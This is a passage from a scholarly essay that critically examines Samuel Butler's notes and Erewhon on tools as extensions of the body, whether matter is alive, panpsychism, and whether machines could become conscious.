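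"Our Trivial Bodies" applies this to Handel, whose music still "pulls us half over London". Butler traces the effort of a horse drawing a carriage to the Albert Hall back to the force Handel generated when he wrote the *Messiah*, and calls the composer a more living power than when he was alive. He says only that the horse's effort is "part outcome" of Handel's work. The coachman and the singers also contribute to the evening, so the effort is not Handel's life in any special sense.

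Butler was still calling bodies and brains tools in 1895, in a passage printed in *The Samuel Butler Collection at Saint John's College, Cambridge* (Jones and Bartholomew, 1921), but he placed a person's true life "in the hearts of others". This fits his rule about use. Elsewhere in the Note-Books he compares books to imprisoned souls until somebody takes them down and reads them. On that view, Handel's life after death depends on people who play and listen to his music.

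In "Croesus and His Kitchen-Maid", Butler treats other people as part of the body. He wants people to identify less with their own cells, or else more with their servants. The maid eats from the table of her rich master, Croesus, and a "golden chain" runs from his pocket to hers. When she lights the kitchen fire, Croesus lights it through her while he sleeps. Her first fit throws the whole house into an uproar, but after many fits the other servants deal with them and Croesus goes on reading his newspaper, just as a practised body manages without conscious attention.

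The comparison of a maid to an organ fits Croesus's side better than hers, since he knows no more about her than a healthy man knows about his liver. Butler says she is more aware of her master than he is of her, and grows more conscious of her fits as the household notices them less. By the definition in "Tools" she is a tool while he uses her, but she also has ends of her own. The dependence runs both ways, since she may "grow a new Croesus" if he dies. Butler jokes that dismissing her is like cutting a small piece from a finger, but he had also heard that several older workers died because a builder closed his business.

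### Did Butler anticipate the extended mind?

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers, asks where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. Its best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. As Gertler describes the case, Otto writes down in a notebook information that most people would remember, and looks it up when he needs it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that some of his beliefs are in the notebook. Wheeler sees the parity principle as a central support for such claims. Roughly, a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

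Neill argues that Butler anticipated this view. The evidence includes the remark in *Erewhon* that a man's memory "goes in his pocket-book", and a passage in *Life and Habit* asking how anyone could draw a line between the parasites within us and the influence of other people. Butler's view is indeed similar, since he too judges a thing by what it does for its user, not by where it is or what it is made of. In the note "Nerves and Postmen", a letter belongs to one nervous system until the writer drops it into the pillar box, and then to another.

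But Clark and Chalmers think Otto has his belief even while the notebook is shut, just as other people believe things they aren't thinking about, whereas under Butler's strict rule about use, a closed notebook is not a tool. Butler is also much freer about what counts as part of a person. Gertler's example of an outside aid to thinking is a calculator that its owner always carries and consistently uses, while Butler's limbs include a train that a passenger takes once. Butler's pocket-book is one item in a comic list of an Englishman's equipment, and he gives no argument that what is written in it is a memory. Neill establishes a resemblance, but offers no evidence that Clark and Chalmers got the idea from Butler.

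Neill is more convincing about writing, which he treats as the most important of Butler's extensions because written words outlive the brain that produced them and can change how later generations think. Butler did not separate inheritance through writing from bodily inheritance, but writing is the one way in which habits learned in a single life clearly reach descendants. It depends on people reading and does not require embryos to remember anything.

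## Where does Butler draw the line between living and non-living?

Whether a machine could have ends of its own depends partly on whether iron and brass can have a mind. In Butler's *Erewhon*, the fictional Book of the Machines argues that they might. In his notes, Butler goes further and doubts that anything is wholly dead or wholly without mind.

### The cooling globe and the potato

The treatise opens in chapter XXIII with the earth as a hot round ball whose crust is slowly cooling. Its author says that a man who knew no physical science, seeing the earth then, would have thought it impossible for such a cinder to produce conscious creatures. Since consciousness arose anyway, the author concludes that it may arise again by some new channel, and that the new kind of mind may differ from an animal's as much as an animal's differs from a plant's. He sees its beginnings in the more advanced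 machines. He grants that they have little consciousness now, but says that a mollusc doesn't have much either, and that machines are changing far faster than animals or plants.

The argument works against the claim that minds can't arise where there were none before, but it gives little reason to expect them in engines. The imaginary observer was wrong because he was ignorant, and his mistake doesn't help us predict which other unlikely things will happen. The moon was also once a hot ball, and it cooled without producing any minds. Rapid improvement doesn't settle the matter either, because engines might become a thousand times better at pumping water without coming any closer to feeling.

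The treatise's author then tries to blur the line between machines and living things. He says a hen's eggshell is pottery the hen makes inside herself. The shell holds the egg just as an egg-cup holds the shell, and he counts both as machines because he defines a machine as only a "device". He is right that bodies contain devices, but nobody supposes that an eggshell is conscious.

His plant examples are harder to dismiss. One kind of plant closes its petals on a fly but not on a raindrop or a piece of stick. A potato in a dark cellar (in fact a near relative of the potato, according to the narrator's footnote) sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. The author credits the potato with "a certain low cunning", and thinks people call potatoes and oysters emotionless because they make no noise when boiled or opened. He answers the objection that light and heat act on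 the potato only chemically and mechanically by asking whether human sensations aren't chemical and mechanical too.

That reply treats people and potatoes alike, but one could equally conclude from it that people are unfeeling mechanisms or that potatoes feel. Butler later recognized this in *Luck, or Cunning?*, where he says that whatever helps to prove that living beings are conscious machines helps equally to prove that machines are unconscious living beings.

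The treatise in *Erewhon* finally offers two possibilities. Perhaps many actions that people call mechanical involve some consciousness, and the higher machines already have the germs of it. Otherwise, mankind descends from things that had no consciousness at all, and conscious machines might likewise descend from unconscious ones. The first inference is too quick, since a plant could be conscious and an engine not. Still, the passage shows that *Erewhon* doesn't commit Butler to the idea that mind emerged from dead matter. He uses both that idea and its opposite because either could frighten the Erewhonians. In the notes he prefers the view that mind was present from the start.

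### Fallen barriers

In "The Omnipresence of Intelligence" Butler expects people to give up the division between organic and inorganic, and with it the division between mind and matter. He says people once denied intelligence to animals, then conceded it, and were now conceding it to plants. They had also given up the divisions between species, between instinct and reason, and between man and the lower animals.

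The failure of earlier divisions in nature is a reason to examine the one between living and non-living closely, but not a reason to expect it to fail too. Naturalists gave up the fixed division between species because they had evidence of common descent, and Butler has no comparable evidence for stones. "Organic and Inorganic" says that the organisation of so-called inorganic matter is too subtle for our senses, and compares this to glaciers, which people looked at for thousands of years before they found out that the ice flowed. People established that by measuring how far the ice had moved, but Butler suggests nothing that anyone could measure in a stone. He says only that reasoning makes its organisation a necessity.

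Butler did have experimental evidence for plants. His friend Alfred Tylor worked on trees and other plants at Carshalton in 1883 and 1884, and reported that they could bend away from an obstacle before touching it. Tylor concluded that they probably had "a dim sort of intelligence". Butler, who saw some of the experiments, thought they proved it. He argued in *Luck, or Cunning?* that people judge a creature's intelligence by whether they can understand it, when they should ask how well it manages its own affairs. This is a useful correction, but it judges intelligence by success, and a shoot may succeed because light and shade change how it grows. Tylor thought the plant's desire for light played some part, but we can't tell from the bending alone whether he was right.

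Butler's other approach is to treat life as a matter of degree. In "Matter and Mind" he compares life and death to heat and cold. Just as nothing is so hot or cold that it couldn't be a little hotter or colder, he argues, there is some death in the highest life and some life in the lowest death. But cold does have a limit, and in 1848 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had already proposed a temperature scale with an absolute zero. Nothing quite reaches it, so Butler could still say that everything has a little heat in it. However, nobody has measured any life in a stone, as physicists can measure its heat.

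The general form of the argument is also faulty. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men have no hair at all. Similarly, some things could be entirely dead even if the boundary between living and dead things is gradual. Biologists still disagree about whether viruses are alive, which supports Butler's doubts about a sharp line but doesn't show that a stone is alive. Butler himself makes a practical concession in the note "Differences". He says that to the metaphysician all differences are differences of degree and everything is finally one, but that living by this would "get us into such a mess" that people had better go on speaking of differences of kind.

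### How matter came to remember

A difficulty in his theory of heredity gave Butler another reason to deny that anything is quite dead. If an embryo grows by remembering what its ancestors did, it seems that it must have been there when they did it. In "Germs within Germs" he asks whether every germ was therefore shut up inside its parent's germ, like a small box in a big one. After a few generations the number of boxes, written in small figures, would stretch from St Paul's to Charing Cross and beyond.

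To "save trouble," Butler supposes that the matter of the germs enters the parents' bodies later. But then that matter took no part in the earlier growth and can't remember it. He avoids this problem by redefining memory as a rhythm that one substance can pass to another, so the matter that remembers need not have been present. This changes his theory more than he admits. In *Life and Habit*, the embryo could remember because it was the same person as its ancestors, but a rhythm can pass between things that are not the same person.

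If the new matter was alive when it entered the body, it had memories of its own. The body must first erase these, which would leave the matter as nearly dead as anything can be, and then bring it to life. Yet Butler, like most naturalists of his day, denied that living things can come from dead matter. He resolves this contradiction by saying that nothing is ever quite dead or quite alive, and that "a little leaven of the one is always left in the other".

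The puzzle comes from treating life as something that each bit of matter either has or lacks. A builder can make a house from bricks that are not even slightly houses themselves, and food may likewise become part of a living body by being rearranged. The naturalists who rejected spontaneous generation denied that whole organisms arise in lifeless broth, but they accepted that a living body can turn food into part of itself.

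*Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy* (Allen, 2023) traces how Butler changed his view of dead matter. In *Life and Habit* (1877), he wrote that matter which cannot remember is dead. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he withdrew the implication that any such matter exists, and asked readers to see every atom as living and able to feel and remember "in a humble way". He thought it more coherent to start with living molecules and explain death as the break-up of their association than to start with dead ones and "smuggle life into them". Most of his notes on matter are undated, but it is fairly certain that he gave up the idea of wholly dead matter between 1877 and 1880, some years after *Erewhon*.

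In a separate argument, in "Atoms and Fixed Laws", Butler says that people who talk of atoms obeying laws must either credit them with will or be talking nonsense, because nothing can obey unless it could also disobey. But a law of nature describes what atoms do, and "obey" is only a figure of speech. Butler adds that free atoms would behave as regularly as bound ones, since they would be certain to use their freedom only in particular ways. If so, no experiment could detect their freedom. He does allow them a little caprice, and gives the example that nitrous acid is more reliable than nitric for etching, though an etcher would probably blame impurities or the temperature. He concludes that on the whole it would be "most convenient" to endow atoms with some consciousness and volition.

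### Making mistakes and telling things apart

In two of the notes, Butler comes closer to saying what distinguishes living things. In "The Power to make Mistakes" he proposes that living things can make mistakes and learn from them. If oxygen could mistake some other gas for hydrogen, and then learn not to, he would call it alive. Oxygen and the stone both fail this test, which is a good one because it depends on something we can observe.

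Butler then weakens his test, which treats making mistakes as a sign of life. Since practice makes actions both unerring and unconscious, he wonders whether gravity might be a very old habit, and whether things could once make mistakes about it. If so, never making mistakes may be a sign of very old life, and nothing could fail the test. He ends the note by offering to say whether the inorganic is alive if anyone will tell him what life is.

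The treatise in *Erewhon* praises engines that do sums and "never drop a figure", and it presents their accuracy as a sign that they will surpass mankind. By Butler's unweakened test, that accuracy counts against their being alive. A machine that made errors and learned to avoid them would be a better candidate.

In "Feeling" Butler says that organic things tell their feelings apart better than inorganic things do, and so remember and recognise them better. People feel with nerves, he argues, but it follows only that things without nerves don't feel as people do. He predicts that people will soon agree that plants feel, and after that stones. He admits that for most purposes one might as well say that inorganic things don't feel. He prefers to say that they feel but hardly know how to distinguish their feelings, because this brings out that feeling depends on noticing differences. But if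 feeling does depend on this, something that notices no differences has no feelings, and Butler gives no example of a stone noticing a difference.

He put it differently in the last chapter of *Luck, or Cunning?*, where he calls feeling an art, like reading and writing, that only the organic world has cultivated. Stones have the germs of feeling, just as the lower animals have the germs of speech, but stones don't feel. The published version is more careful and leaves a real difference between a stone and an oyster.

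### Vibrations in one substance

To join the organic to the inorganic, Butler needed some process that both shared, and he looked for it in vibration. In "Contributions to Evolution" he says that he had first connected vibrations with memory in *Unconscious Memory*, and that he now wanted to connect them with the body too. Jones dates this plan to 1885. The theory runs roughly as follows:

1. There is only one substance, and when it is at rest nothing can perceive it.
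2. Vibration makes it perceptible, and the kind of vibration decides whether it appears as hydrogen, as sodium or as a chicken.
3. Thoughts, desires and memories are vibrations as well.
4. The same vibrations can therefore make a chick in the egg want iron for its blood and turn the contents of the egg into what it wants.

Butler also used the theory to explain why some matter evolves and other matter doesn't. Protoplasm is sticky enough for vibrations to last a long time in it, so a piece that breaks off carries very old ones. In air and water they soon fade, so "young air" and "young water", as he puts it, are born fully grown and have nothing to develop. The vibrations inside an organism are also weak. Neill explains that Butler thought they could produce no action until something outside the organism prompted them, so an embryo will repeat its ancestors' growth only in surroundings much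 like theirs.

Allen attributes the idea of memory as a vibration to Ewald Hering, and says that Butler was noncommittal about it at first and warmed to it later. In the 1885 note, however, Butler says that the suggestion alarmed him, so he "fathered it upon Professor Hering" by taking hold of a sentence or two in Hering's lecture, though Hering had never meant anything of the kind. Butler was unreliable about dates, but he had no obvious reason to accuse himself of this. Allen says that scientists received the vibration theory less warmly than the memory theory.

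Butler thought chemistry supported his view. He cited the law of John Newlands, who had found that similar elements recur at regular intervals when arranged by atomic weight. Butler took this to mean that there is only one substance, which doesn't follow. He was partly right that the elements are not entirely different substances, since all atoms consist of the same few kinds of particle. But an atom is iron or sodium because of the number of protons in its nucleus, and vibrating the atom doesn't change that number. A chick can't make iron out of other elements either, so the hen has to put it in the egg.

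Butler himself undermines the theory in the note "Motion". He regrets a phrase in *Luck, or Cunning?* about an eternal, unchangeable substance beneath everything. He now says that such a substance is as good as nothing if nobody can ever know it, and that if it changes, people can know it by its changes. He proposes to manage with motion alone, asking, "Why have two ideas when one will do?" He ends the note by saying that he is just recovering from influenza and has no doubt been writing nonsense. His proposal also conflicts with "Matter and Mind", where he says that we can't imagine motion without something that moves.

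### Bones and boots

Butler's fullest published argument is in the chapters on protoplasm in *Luck, or Cunning?*, and it doesn't rely on vibrations. In 1879 the biologist George Allman told the British Association that life and protoplasm are always found together. Butler replies that bone, hair and horny skin are not protoplasm, so on Allman's view most of the body is no more alive than a coat. A broken bone heals, but Allman's supporters would have to say that the protoplasm inside the bone mends it, as a man might mend broken china.

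If the hard skin of the heel is instead alive because living matter uses it, then a boot is also a little alive while somebody is wearing it. Butler quotes the philosopher Giordano Bruno, one of whose characters says that a man's hat is alive when his head is in it. If the boot is dead, the skin must be dead too, and by the same reasoning so must nearly all of the body. Butler concludes that everything is both alive and dead, in different proportions. He admits that the most sensible course would be to refuse the discussion from the start, before someone founds a society for the prevention of cruelty to chairs and tables. But anyone who grants that a healthy brain is more alive than the end of a fingernail has already accepted that there are degrees of being alive.

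The argument is effective against Allman's definition, but Butler overlooks the possibility that life belongs to the whole animal. A person can be fully alive and still have dead hair. The boot differs from the skin of the heel because the body grew the skin and will replace it. Butler assumes that if the chemical elements of protoplasm aren't alive, only a soul could make a living thing out of them, but a whole may do things none of its parts can.

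Butler was arguing here against a wider attempt to leave mind out of the world, which he blamed on the theory of natural selection. In 1874 T. H. Huxley had suggested that animals are conscious automata, whose feelings accompany their actions without causing them, like the whistle on a locomotive. Butler objected that people still explain actions by feelings, as when a man knocks someone down because he is angry. The idea that atoms are alive appealed to him partly because it puts mind in everything, so nobody can leave it out.

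### What becomes of the machines?

Panpsychism is the view that all matter has some element of consciousness. Holbo (2018), in *Panpsychism, Erewhon Edition*, finds what are in effect arguments for it in *Erewhon*, and Danta (2021), in *Panpsychism and speculative evolutionary aesthetics*, holds that Butler uses it in the novel to speculate that machines might one day become conscious. The label fits one of the two possibilities that the treatise's author offers, but it fits the notes much better, because in them Butler puts some mind into every atom and doesn't keep the alternative open. Allen prefers the term hylozoism, which is the view that all matter is alive. Butler saw little difference between the two views, since he says a thing becomes more living the better it knows its own mind.

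If all matter has some life, a machine isn't dead just because it is made of iron. But the same is true of a horseshoe, and of the ore in the ground. An engine also doesn't necessarily have a mind because its atoms do, just as a crowd doesn't have a toothache because several people in it have one. Philosophers now call this the combination problem. Butler touches on it when he says that we must still decide whether something is a single thing or only a collection. In *Erewhon*, the treatise's author had called the steam engine a city or society, which suggests a collection.

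By 1887 Butler also thought that a machine has an "aroma" of life only while somebody is using it. He says he had not insisted on this in *Erewhon* because he did not yet fully know what he meant. So in his later work an engine has two kinds of life, the faint life of its iron and the life it borrows from its driver, and neither is the independent mind that the Erewhonians feared.

The idea of discrimination leaves more room for that fear. The treatise observes that when one locomotive whistles and another gets out of its way, the second "hears" only through its driver's ears, and it predicts that machines will eventually do their own hearing. By Butler's standard in "Feeling", a machine that could tell one sound from another without a driver would rank well above a stone. That ranking would depend on what the machine could do, not on the theory that stones have minds.

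### The next kingdom

In "The Super-Organic Kingdom" Butler again predicts that something new will succeed the present forms of life. He says that a solid inorganic kingdom followed a gaseous one, the organic kingdom followed that, and a further kingdom is now developing. Its members, he says, will be no more subject to our ideas than we are to those of stones or water. The treatise in *Erewhon* makes nearly the same argument, that fire was once the end of all things, and later rocks and water were, so animal life need not be the end either.

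The treatise predicts that the next kingdom will be mechanical, as Butler did in 1863. In the note, however, Butler finds the germs of the next kingdom in "the less practical and more emotional side of our nature", and especially in people's interest in their own past and future. He had once praised machines for their lack of greed and jealousy, but here the next kingdom grows out of feeling.

The prediction is vaguer than the earlier one, and Butler offers less evidence for it. For the earlier one he could point to two centuries of improvement in engines, but here he doesn't show that people are becoming more emotional or more far-sighted. He also warns that the older kingdoms survive in the newer ones. A man shot out of a cannon is in effect "a mere stone", however much he cares about his future. Butler doesn't mention machines in the note. They might still belong to the new kingdom as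 the limbs of people who remember and plan. Because the note is undated, we can't tell from it whether he had once given machines that place and later taken it away.
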